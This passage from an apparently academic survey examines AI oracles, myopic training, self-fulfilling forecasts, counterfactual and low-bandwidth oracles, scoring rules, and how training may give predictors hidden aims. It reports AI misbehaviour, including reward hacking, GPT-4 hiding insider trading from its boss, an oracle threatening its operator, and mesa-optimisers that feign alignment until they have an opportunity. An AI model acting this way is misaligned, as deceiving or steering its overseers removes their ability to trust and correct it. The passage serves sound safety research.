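Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about this system. First, in the limit of many episodes, it collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. They call this human-level intelligence, and they suspect it would actually perform far better than any person. Second, the system probably ends up planning only with "benign" models. In a benign model, nothing the system causes in the outside world during an episode can change that episode's rewards, so a system that plans with one has no use for power there.

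The safety result depends on more than the short horizon, because the system acts on what its model predicts, and its model could be wrong. Suppose the operator has always typed a reward and the computer has always stored the same number. The system's experience then fits two models equally well, one in which the reward is the number the operator types and one in which it is the number the computer stores. If the system uses the second model, it might still see a benefit in tampering with the stored number after the episode. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a reassuring causal diagram does not by itself guarantee safe behaviour.

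One approach is to penalise models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. A model that also tracks the outside world during the episode should need more memory than one that tracks only the operator and the computer. A severe enough penalty can bring the probability that the system eventually settles on benign models arbitrarily close to 1.

Both results depend on assumptions:

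- **The truth is among the candidates.** The correct description of the world must be one of the models the system considers. Guaranteeing this takes an enormous collection, such as every computable model, so nobody could run the system.
- **Dangerous models need more memory.** Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign must use more memory than the true one. Only the safety result needs this.

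The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning and found that those built for larger environments used more memory. This fits the general idea, but they didn't test whether a benign model of a conversation is smaller than a dangerous one.

The results also describe the system's behavior in the limit, and they give no date by which it becomes safe. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that the system should learn early on that no reward follows the end of an episode, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, still offers only informal claims about this period.

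Even so, the proof is a good answer to the claim on LessWrong that an oracle with goals needs a full specification of human values. The system has a goal and could be very capable, but nobody has to tell it what people value, because its goal ends too soon for power to be useful. It meets the first of the five conditions for a conflict, since it chooses its words for their effect on the operator, but not the third, which is having a goal that extends beyond the present answer.

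### What a short horizon costs

The operator of this system must give the reward before anyone can try out the answer. If the question is how to treat a cancer, the operator can reward a proposal for looking good, but not for curing patients five years later. Cohen and colleagues admit that the system has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, because people could discover a faulty answer, learn from it and try again. They suggest using the next episode to ask the system for the best argument against its proposal.

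That is reasonable for a faulty proof but less so for a faulty plan to release a modified virus, because people might discover the fault too late. The resulting deaths wouldn't affect the system's score, so it would have no reason to cause or prevent them. Cohen and colleagues also discuss whether the system might threaten the operator to get a higher reward, which would be a small conflict over the rewards for one session. They don't think this is extremely dangerous, because the system could carry out a threat only through the operator, who could do nothing after leaving.

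Short horizons also make long tasks harder to learn. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes how they leave the user with the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier steps contributed to a later success. In chess, an ordinary reinforcement learner can discover that giving up a queen wins the game ten moves later. A system that counts only the reward for the next move will learn the sacrifice only if the user already knows that it's good and rewards it. This limits the system's ingenuity and leaves the user responsible for avoiding harmful long-term consequences.

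*MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, tries to recover some of the lost usefulness. The system is trained with γ = 0, so it learns to maximise only the reward for its next action. But that reward includes an overseer's judgement, made before the outcome is known, of how well the action will serve the long-term goal. In the chess example, the system can learn the sacrifice if the overseer can see that it is promising, even though the win comes later.

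This should reduce reward hacking over several steps, in which a system takes actions that look innocent one by one but together produce a high score without doing the task. *MONA* acknowledges that judging very long or consequential single steps is also very hard. For an oracle, a short horizon removes the reason to collect computing power for later questions, but the system still has a reason to please the overseer who judges its current answer, since approval is part of its score.

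### Whether training on short horizons produces short-sighted systems

A system trained to optimize only its next answer can still behave as though it plans much further ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes how repeated retraining can cause this. Suppose a company scores each answer by how many questions the customer asks over the following year. The oracle always picks the answer with the highest predicted score, without planning later ones. The company then collects data from this new version, retrains the predictions and repeats the process.

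Each answer's score now depends partly on the answers that later versions give to the same customer. After enough rounds, the oracle favours answers that lead to higher-scoring later ones, for instance by leaving the customer slightly unsure and likely to return. If the predictions are accurate enough, the process converges on the best long-term strategy, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would. The paper therefore suggests treating the longest period the score covers, here a year, as the system's effective horizon. It also cautions that such accurate predictions are probably hard to get in practice, especially when users and their surroundings keep changing.

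A designer can avoid this by scoring an answer only on what is known when the oracle gives it, but that may not be enough. *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a hypothetical company that wants a model to maximise the company's long-term profit and immediately rewards actions that seem likely to do so. The model might learn to aim for the immediate reward. But if the people giving the rewards are good at judging what helps in the long run, the highest-scoring model may be one that aims for long-term profit. An oracle's developers could make the same mistake by rewarding answers that seem best for humanity over the next century.

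This objection also applies to *MONA*'s approval, which is designed to reward actions for their expected long-term value. The objection shows only that a short training horizon can't rule out a long-term aim, not that the system will acquire one. Cohen and colleagues' system avoids the problem because its algorithm explicitly calculates which text will earn the most reward in the current episode, so its horizon is written into the formula. A trained neural network has no such formula, and it would earn the same score with a long-term aim as with a short-term one if both led to the same answers during training.

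## Predictions that change what they predict

An oracle whose only goal is the accuracy of its current answer gains nothing from having more computing power later. But it can still gain by influencing its readers if they can affect what it is predicting. This is true of many of the forecasts people most want, such as whether prices will rise or a bank will fail.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. For a yes-or-no event, publishing a forecast *q* makes the probability of the event *f*(*q*), where *f* describes how people react. A forecast is self-consistent if *q* = *f*(*q*), meaning that it is still correct after everyone has read it.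 Such a *q* is called a fixed point of *f*.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to fail this month, and prints the answer. If the forecast is below 0.5, depositors leave their money in the bank and it fails with probability 0.2. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, enough depositors withdraw their savings to raise the probability to 0.95. The forecasts 0.2 and 0.95 are both self-consistent, so whichever of them the newspaper prints will be correct.

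Two forecasts of whether a bank will fail can both be accurate and still get different scores. A common penalty is the squared error, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast probability of failure and *y* is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) splits the expected penalty into two parts. If *p* is the true probability of failure, the expected penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first part measures how wrong the forecast is, and the second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is exactly right.

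For both self-consistent forecasts, the first part is zero. The second part is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. The logarithmic penalty that developers use for language models gives the same ranking, with about 0.50 for the calm forecast and 0.20 for the alarming one. Any process that selects forecasts for accuracy will therefore favour the alarming forecast, which causes the run.

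The oracle doesn't have to want a bank run for this to happen. The alarming forecast scores better because a nearly certain failure is easier to predict than a merely likely survival. If the calm forecast had lowered the risk to 0.02, its penalty would have been about 0.02, and selection for accuracy would have protected the bank. Selection for accuracy favours whatever outcome is most predictable, which may be good or bad for people. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an extreme version of this worry from earlier work, that dead people are more predictable than live ones.

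An oracle that picks 0.95 for this reason meets the first condition for a conflict, because it chooses its output for the effect it will have. But its aim extends only to the end of the month, when the prediction is scored, and it can do little to resist correction with a single number. A written answer would give it more opportunity to resist. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it words an answer may choose wording that makes the answer come true. For example, it could add an argument that any rescue of the bank is bound to fail.

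The highest-scoring forecast may not even be self-consistent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a smoother bank run, in which the probability of failure has no sudden jump. The self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, but the oracle's best forecast under the squared penalty is 1, because exaggerating makes the failure more certain. A forecast of 1 raises the true probability to 0.946, so the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a correct forecast of 0.9.

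Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large Covid outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always happens, so no forecast is correct. Such cases require a sudden jump in people's reactions. If the actual probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast always matches the probability it produces (a fixed point). The example also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of a warning's value, because a forecast of 0.9 that prompts distancing and prevents the outbreak gets a squared-error penalty of 0.81.

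Some evidence suggests that ordinary people make predictions come true. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI followed a fixed, arbitrary policy and learned nothing during the task, but its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent because the participants changed their behaviour. The increase came from the groups for whom it always predicted two boxes, while accuracy stayed about the same where it always predicted one. The effect was modest and the game artificial, but an observer who looked only at the accuracy might have concluded that the AI was getting better at predicting people.

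A good track record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster isn't steering events. The newspaper's oracle would have an excellent record if it printed 0.95 for every bank in the country. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes a related point mathematically, showing that a predictor can shape the data and still produce forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from the true outcomes.

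How much a forecaster can steer events depends on its audience. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning, which fits the forecast better to the world, from steering, which changes the world to fit the forecast. They use the term "performative power" for how far a platform can steer people through its predictions. An oracle that every depositor consults has far more of this power over a national bank than one with a dozen readers.

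### Old data, new data and deliberate search

Whether an oracle will choose the alarming forecast depends on how its developers build it. A simplified version of a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues illustrates three cases. The coin lands heads with probability 0.7 when nobody makes a forecast. Publishing a forecast that heads has probability *q* changes this to 0.7 + 0.2 × (*q* − 0.5), so confident forecasts of heads make heads a little more likely.

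A system trained on fixed records from before anyone read its forecasts will answer 0.7 for the coin. Publishing this forecast raises the true probability to 0.74, so the forecast is slightly wrong. The system has affected the coin, but its training did not reward it for doing so, because the records were the same whatever it predicted.

Now suppose the developers retrain the system on the results. It answers 0.74, which moves the coin's probability to 0.748. After the next round it answers 0.748, and its forecasts keep rising until they settle at 0.75, the only self-consistent forecast. Each round of training treats the latest results as fixed and fits the forecast to them, without comparing the results that different forecasts would have produced.

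A system that searches over its own effects does make this comparison and answers about 0.83. The coin then lands heads with probability 0.77, so the forecast is off by nearly seven percentage points, but its expected penalty is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the self-consistent forecast. The gain is small because the coin responds only weakly to forecasts.

The difference matters more for the bank. Retraining ends at 0.2 if the first published forecast is below 0.5 and at 0.95 if it is above 0.5, so retraining can cause a run by accident. The searching system chooses 0.95 wherever it starts.

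Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges on a stable model, which further retraining does not change, if the penalty is well behaved and the data do not react too strongly to the model. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to any algorithm that keeps learning from new data, provided its average penalty approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. But a stable model can still perform badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges on the model with the highest penalty of all, counting the model's effect on the data.

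Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), an informal story about a general-purpose prediction machine, prompted a debate about which of these cases to expect. Demski noted that it relates to oracles and to inner optimisers, which are search processes that may arise inside a trained network. One reply, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, describes how the machine could reach a self-consistent forecast without modelling the effects of its forecasts. If its operators keep asking the same question, the machine treats each previous forecast as another fact about the world, and its answers change until they settle. It might also predict this process and give the final answer at once. If the forecast is detailed enough, people could see from it how the process would unfold and avoid an outcome they did not want.

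The reply is right that self-consistent forecasts don't require scheming. They also don't require a search for the most predictable outcome, which is the more worrying behaviour. Hudson lists four ways this search could arise even if no developer trains for it. A network might learn to compare possible forecasts by their expected score. Selection among whole models, such as through competition between companies, could favour models that steer outcomes. A model trained only on history might generalise badly when it is deployed somewhere it has influence and can detect that. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent, the usual procedure of adjusting a network's weights a little at a time to reduce its penalty.

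Training a model on old data is not a complete safeguard. Historical records contain many forecasts that moved markets, so a capable model could learn how its own forecast would affect a bank. If either of two forecasts would make itself true, both would be correct, and the model's past training would not settle which one it gives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a predictor meant to forecast the effects of its own answers without ever being rewarded for those effects in training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) covers the language models that developers are now training as forecasters, and it lists self-fulfilling forecasts, such as a predicted recession that frightens investors, among the problems that still need research.

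### Experiments with hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested the selection route in very small environments. They call an incentive hidden if a learner would never learn to act on it, even though doing so would improve its score. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal such an incentive without changing how the learner is scored.

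In the first test, a system predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes trivial to predict. The system fails the test if it accepts an extra squared error of a little over 0.25 now to make later predictions easier.

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but loses it a full point in the next. An agent that always defects gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation would mean it was acting for the sake of later rounds.

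Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Adding population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth, changed the results. Large populations often failed, particularly when replacements were frequent. Each learner still trained only on its immediate score, but the replacement step favored learners that were doing well, and some of them were doing well because of what they had done to their environment earlier.

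A longer time horizon in the outer process does not fully explain this, because failures occurred even when it replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributed: an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. They tested this without an outer process, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent was again set to count only immediate reward, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

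They also simulated a news recommender that predicts which type of article each user will click. The simulation assumes that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that users who dislike what they see come back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. In most runs, the audience ended up with only one type of user. Population-based training produced these larger effects only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker predictors are not good enough to exploit the incentive to influence users.

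Context swapping, the proposed remedy, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever it changed. In both small tests, this returned the learners' behaviour to nearly normal, though some small populations still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation.

These environments were built to contain the incentive, so the experiments can't show how often real systems would find one. They do show that a short horizon in the training formula is not enough to keep a system from following such an incentive if something outside the formula selects for results. A newspaper selects this way when it tries ten forecasting models and keeps the one with the best record. If one of them is alarmist about banks, it may well win because its warnings can help cause the bank runs it predicts,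 even though none of the models chose its forecasts for their effects.

### Oracles that nobody reads, and oracles with few answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke designed the counterfactual oracle to remove the incentive. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which nobody sees the answer. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it with the hidden answer and scores the oracle. If there is no erasure, the oracle scores zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Its score depends only on occasions when its answer could not have influenced anything, so the best answer is the probability of the event given that nobody reads the answer.

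The design has practical drawbacks. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, the oracle learns from only one answer in 100. The automatic system must be impossible to manipulate and able to settle the question. To learn whether a treatment works, people must try it after an erasure, without having seen the oracle's opinion. They also must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* needs no real erasures, because they happen only in the model of the world that the oracle uses for planning.

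A more basic limit is that the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. Suppose depositors are so nervous that the bank would fail with probability 0.6 even without a forecast. A perfectly trained counterfactual oracle answers 0.6. The newspaper prints this, the depositors panic, and the true probability becomes 0.95. If the newspaper had printed 0.2, depositors would have stayed calm and the forecast would have been correct.

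Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this kind of error with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 per cent of the prediction. A company that would make 6 if no one read the prediction makes 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. Even with perfect training, it would underestimate this company's profit by 1.8 when its prediction was published.

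In the bank example, the counterfactual oracle causes a run by mistake, without improving its score. This is an improvement over an oracle that causes the run because it scores better that way. The answer of 0.6 is also what a regulator needs to decide whether to step in, provided the regulator reads it before the depositors do. For warnings in general, a forecast of what will happen if nobody is warned is often more useful than one that accounts for the public's reaction.

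The low-bandwidth oracle, also from Armstrong and O'Rourke, limits the damage an answer can do by restricting the oracle to a short list of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies. Its designers try to make sure nothing on the list could persuade anyone to release the oracle. If they are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, they can allow 32 possible answers. Asking two such oracles for 5 bits each would allow 1,024 possible answers, but this is safe only if the designers can check and score the first half before asking for the second. Otherwise, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message.

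This works against elaborate persuasion but not against a self-fulfilling forecast. If the newspaper's oracle may say only "fail" or "survive", and "fail" comes true 95 per cent of the time and "survive" 80 per cent, an oracle that considers the effects of its answer still says "fail". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. That test rules out the bank question if the bank would fail with probability 0.2 when the oracle says nothing, because the best answer in that case is "survive". But if that probability is 0.6, the best answer is "fail" either way, so the question passes the test and the bank run still happens.

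### Changing the score

Another approach is to keep publishing the forecasts and look for a better scoring rule. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting its true belief. The squared and logarithmic penalties are both strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues asked how far strict properness holds when forecasts do affect events, counting a forecast as honest if it is self-consistent.

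They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which a different forecast scores better. When the function *f* is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth family, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

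A partial solution exists for events with only two possible outcomes. If the designers know a limit on how strongly the event reacts to the forecast, they can construct a scoring rule under which the best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as they like. However, such a rule rewards accuracy very unevenly. Suppose a change in the forecast can move the true probability by at most the same amount, and the designers want errors of no more than about one percentage point. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, accuracy near a probability of two thirds then counts about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near one half. A system trained on such a score would probably be very bad at forecasting evenly balanced events. They also proved that every rule with this guarantee is uneven in the same way, and that no rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes.

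Even under the two-outcome rule, an oracle choosing among several honest forecasts always prefers the highest or the lowest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. That doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which applies to three or more outcomes.

Asking for conditional forecasts avoids part of the problem. A regulator can ask how likely the bank is to fail if the government guarantees deposits, and how likely if it doesn't. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct forecasts always exist when the forecast influences the event only through the action named in the condition. But the oracle can now influence which action people choose. In an example they adapt from earlier work, one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Suppose these are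 treatments A and B, and a doctor picks the one with the higher forecast. If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If it claims instead that A works only 20 per cent of the time, the doctor picks B, so the false forecast for A is never tested. The forecast for B is exactly right, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19.

The doctor could expose such lies by sometimes choosing treatments at random, but would have to be willing to give patients the worse treatment. Boeken and colleagues analyse two other remedies. In the first, the oracle is scored mainly on the doctor's own measure of how well things turned out, with a small bonus for accuracy. This removes the reason to lie, but it requires the doctor to express everything that matters as a number, which people hoped using an oracle would let them avoid.

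In the second, the score leaves out the uncertainty that no forecast could have avoided and penalises only (*p* − *q*)². For the bank, 0.2 and 0.95 would then both get a perfect score, so the oracle would gain nothing from a run and have no reason to prevent one. The scorer must also estimate the true probability from at least two comparable outcomes for each action people take, which is difficult if there is only one bank.

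Hudson instead makes two or more predictors compete. Each one's final score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If a lie steers the doctor to the treatment whose outcome is easier to predict, every predictor's accuracy rises by the same amount, so the differences don't change. Suppose one predictor says A works 20 per cent of the time and the other honestly says 50 per cent. The doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each treatment and picks A. The liar's expected penalty is then 0.34 and the honest predictor's is 0.25, so the honest one wins by 0.09.

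Hudson proved that under this competitive, zero-sum score, the decision maker chooses the best action and gets honest forecasts about it whenever no predictor can gain by changing its forecast alone. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, Hudson trained predictors directly on the effects of their forecasts. Predictors trained with an ordinary score became less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's results stopped improving. With the competitive score, both accuracy and results kept improving. Training with the competitive score also removed steering that a model had already learned, in one version faster than training in which forecasts could not influence events.

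The method has been tested only in this toy setting, and the proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information and aim only to maximize their scores. The second assumption is harder to guarantee. Two predictors that give the same false forecast both score zero, as they would if both were honest, so if training had given them another shared aim, they could lie together without lowering their scores.

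## How training can give a predictor goals

Hudson's proof assumes that predictors aim only to maximise their scores, but training could produce one with a different aim. Bengio and colleagues call this implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may not be able to detect from the system's outputs. They trace it to the human writing language models learn to imitate, and to later training that rewards the models for pleasing human raters. An aim might also come from text the model attributes to another AI, or from a search process that forms inside the network because searching improves its predictions.

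### Imitating people who have aims

Suppose the text used in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, includes a letter from a tenant facing eviction. The tenant is likely to plead, bargain or threaten, so the model can predict the letter better if it represents what the tenant wants and which arguments might work on the landlord. The model's score depends on how well it predicts the text, not on whether the tenant keeps the flat.

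If a story describes a computer that is about to be switched off, a good predictor will often continue it with the computer resisting, because that happens in many such stories. Bengio and colleagues think models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation through this kind of imitation. A chatbot is open to the same influence because it is in effect a character too. Its prompt describes a conversation with an AI assistant, and the network writes the assistant's lines.

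People who think of language models as simulators reply that the network is distinct from the characters it writes. The same network would write the landlord's answer just as readily, and it would end the story with an eviction if that were most likely. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) accept a general version of this view, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a predictor can represent agents with any aim, and any level of skill up to its own, without sharing that aim. They add that a pure predictor would never turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would.

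This seems right about pretraining, where the network's predictions don't change the text. A simulated character is also short-lived, and one that exists for a single answer has no reason to care whether it is switched on tomorrow. This offers less protection in a deployed chatbot, because nearly every conversation opens with a similar prompt, which may bring back the same character with the same aims. Anyone who follows a character's bad advice also bears the consequences, whether or not the network shared the character's aim.

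An experiment by Scheurer and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell a character's aim from the model's own. They had GPT-4 act as an investment manager in a simulated stock market, rather than just answer questions. It received an insider tip, traded on it and then hid this from its boss, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the prompt supplied both the role and the pressure to perform, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. On this view, GPT-4 was convincingly portraying a dishonest trader, much as a person might read out a misleading script that somebody else wrote.

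The objection is fair, but Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm, and it could still harm a firm that gave a model the same role with real money. The source of the aim matters more for the remedy, because a new prompt can remove an aim that came from the old prompt but not one that training has put into the weights.

### Predicting what another AI would write

A predictor asked for an exceptionally good document must in effect estimate who could have written it. Hubinger and colleagues note that people most likely played a superb chess game from 1990, whereas a computer almost certainly played one from 2022. Similarly, if the prompt is the title page of a complete solution to a problem that nobody has come close to solving, the most likely author may be an AI, possibly a misaligned one that wrote the document to manipulate its readers.

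The likely author of a predicted document can depend on which document is requested, even when the predictor's beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the predictor puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence exists at 1 in 1,000, with an even chance that such a system would publish the requested document. If the document is a routine review of cancer treatments, which people would produce half the time anyway, the chance that the AI wrote it is only about 1 in 1,000. If the document is a complete cure for cancer, which people would produce once in 10,000 times, the chance is 0.0005 ÷ (0.0005 + 0.0001), or about 83 per cent.

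Training still rewards only accurate continuations. But a predictor that accurately imitates a manipulative AI writes what that AI would write to influence the reader, so the answer could be as dangerous as if the predictor had that aim itself. This matters even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a human researcher who was doing their best to behave exactly as a malign superintelligence would. The training data doesn't have to contain such an AI either, since the predictor only has to understand that one could exist.

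Hubinger and colleagues give only slight evidence that models consider whether an AI might have written a text. They gave one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a short article, which it then credited to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author straight after the heading, the model answered "Sophia". The model was only completing text, without tools, and the researchers caution that its instruction training may have biased it towards calling itself an AI.

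A predictor might also conclude that it is the author of the text it is predicting. Whatever it wrote would then be a correct prediction, so accuracy would no longer constrain what it writes. In the terms used for the bank forecasts, every answer would be a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to solve this problem for commercial reasons, since such a model would be useless for almost anything.

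They see no such commercial pressure to stop a model from imitating other AIs. Their main proposal is to ask only for what people would write in a world without advanced AI, and to train the model on text marked with its true date and source so that its predictions reflect those conditions. This gets harder as the request becomes more ambitious, because at some point no human could plausibly have written the answer. They recommend the approach for human-level and slightly superhuman work, which excludes much of what people would want from a superintelligent oracle.

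### Rewarding answers that raters approve

When developers reward a model for winning raters' approval, its score depends on how its answers affect the raters. Bengio and colleagues argue that this selects for outputs that steer people. However, the same training can be understood as a way of adjusting the model's predictions.

Developers often add a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from the pretrained model's probabilities. If the training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/*β*, where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives a frank answer 70 per cent of the time and a flattering one 30 per cent, and raters score the frank answer 0 and the flattering one 1. The flattering answer's probability would rise to 54 per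 cent with *β* = 1, and to 98 per cent with *β* = 0.2.

On this reading, the model is still a predictor, but training has changed whom it predicts, from a typical author to a more flattering one. Hubinger and colleagues call this the RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) conditioning hypothesis and consider it plausible but uncertain. If the hypothesis is true, developers can make the model safer by choosing a better author for it to predict. If the model is instead an agent that seeks high ratings, changing the reward might only teach it another way to get them.

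The formula can't settle this, because it gives the probability of each answer but not the process that produces it. A network could write the flattering answer because it is predicting a flatterer, or because it has calculated what will earn the highest rating. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training might favour calculating what earns high ratings. A network that at first simulates a helpful person in full might end up keeping only the part that plans how to be helpful, since the rest of the person earns no reward. Or the kind of helpful person that raters like might take so much detail to specify that a general procedure for getting high ratings would be simpler.

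They also suggest that reward training may make it more useful for a model to understand its own situation. In pretraining, this knowledge helps only a little, for instance in predicting how developers collected the text. A model trying to earn ratings can use it all the time. A system would also need it to deceive its trainers deliberately.

### Search that forms inside the network

A network trained purely on accuracy might still acquire an aim if pursuing one helped it to be accurate. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches among possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks may be like the bottle cap,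 in that training did the searching for them. But training could also produce a network that does its own searching, which the paper calls a mesa-optimiser and others call an inner optimiser.

The inner optimiser's objective is whatever gave good results in training, and it may differ from what the developers were rewarding. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would get the same reward either way. In a building with blue doors and red chairs, an agent that had learned to seek red things would navigate just as skilfully to a chair.

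Training favours search when the tasks are too varied to prepare for individually. Hubinger et al. illustrate this with a toy model in which training has *P* bits of optimisation, each of which halves the number of candidates still under consideration. There are *N* kinds of task, each needing its own solution. Training uses *f*(*x*) bits to build a network that can do *x* bits of search itself, and divides the remaining bits among the tasks to prepare for them. The total optimisation applied to each task is therefore (*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

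If *P* = 100 and, for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best choice with two kinds of task is *x* = 1, which gives 50.5 bits per task, compared with 50 for a network that never searches. With 20 kinds, the best choice is *x* = 10, which uses the whole budget to build the search and gives each task 10 bits instead of 5. An oracle that answers questions on any subject looks more like the second case.

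A search procedure can also be shorter to write down than a long list of answers, and training tends towards compact solutions. Training a network to predict people also makes search more likely, since a network that represents how people choose means to their ends could reuse that machinery to make its own choices. But simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe need no search, and a penalty on computing time discourages it. Gradient descent also changes a network a little at a time, so it may never find a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place. According to the paper, the conditions that produce inner optimisers were very poorly understood, and the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous ones.

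Even if a predictor contains such a search, it may only be searching for the most likely next word. The predictor would then be like a chess engine, which has no aim beyond the game. The more worrying case is a network that has a long-term aim and predicts well during training only because poor predictions would lead gradient descent to change it. It would keep giving excellent answers until it had a good opportunity to pursue that aim.

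*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that pretraining is less likely than most training to produce a network that has its own aim and pretends to share the intended one. An aim like satisfying human preferences takes a lot of detail to specify, so a network might more easily end up with a simple aim of its own and the insight that it should pretend. But any good predictor already contains a detailed model of the world, so the aim of predicting what comes next takes very little extra detail to specify. Pretraining also gives no direct reward for planning ahead.

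However, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues find a gap in their own argument. The network must somehow represent which stream of data it is predicting, including in situations that never came up in training, such as a question typed by a user long after the developers stopped collecting text. They worry that a policy of acting in whatever way gains the most power could be a compact substitute for that representation. A predictor must also represent people who make long-term plans, so later reward training could repurpose its machinery for planning. They still regard prediction as the easiest known aim to instil safely, which is hopeful but leaves open whether pretraining actually instils it.

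### Whether counting possible goals shows anything

Some of the fear of hidden aims comes from a counting argument that Joe Carlsmith stated in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer, meaning a model that behaves well only as part of a longer plan, could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a model that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. There seem to be more ways to be a schemer, so by this argument we should expect training to produce one unless there is some reason it wouldn't.

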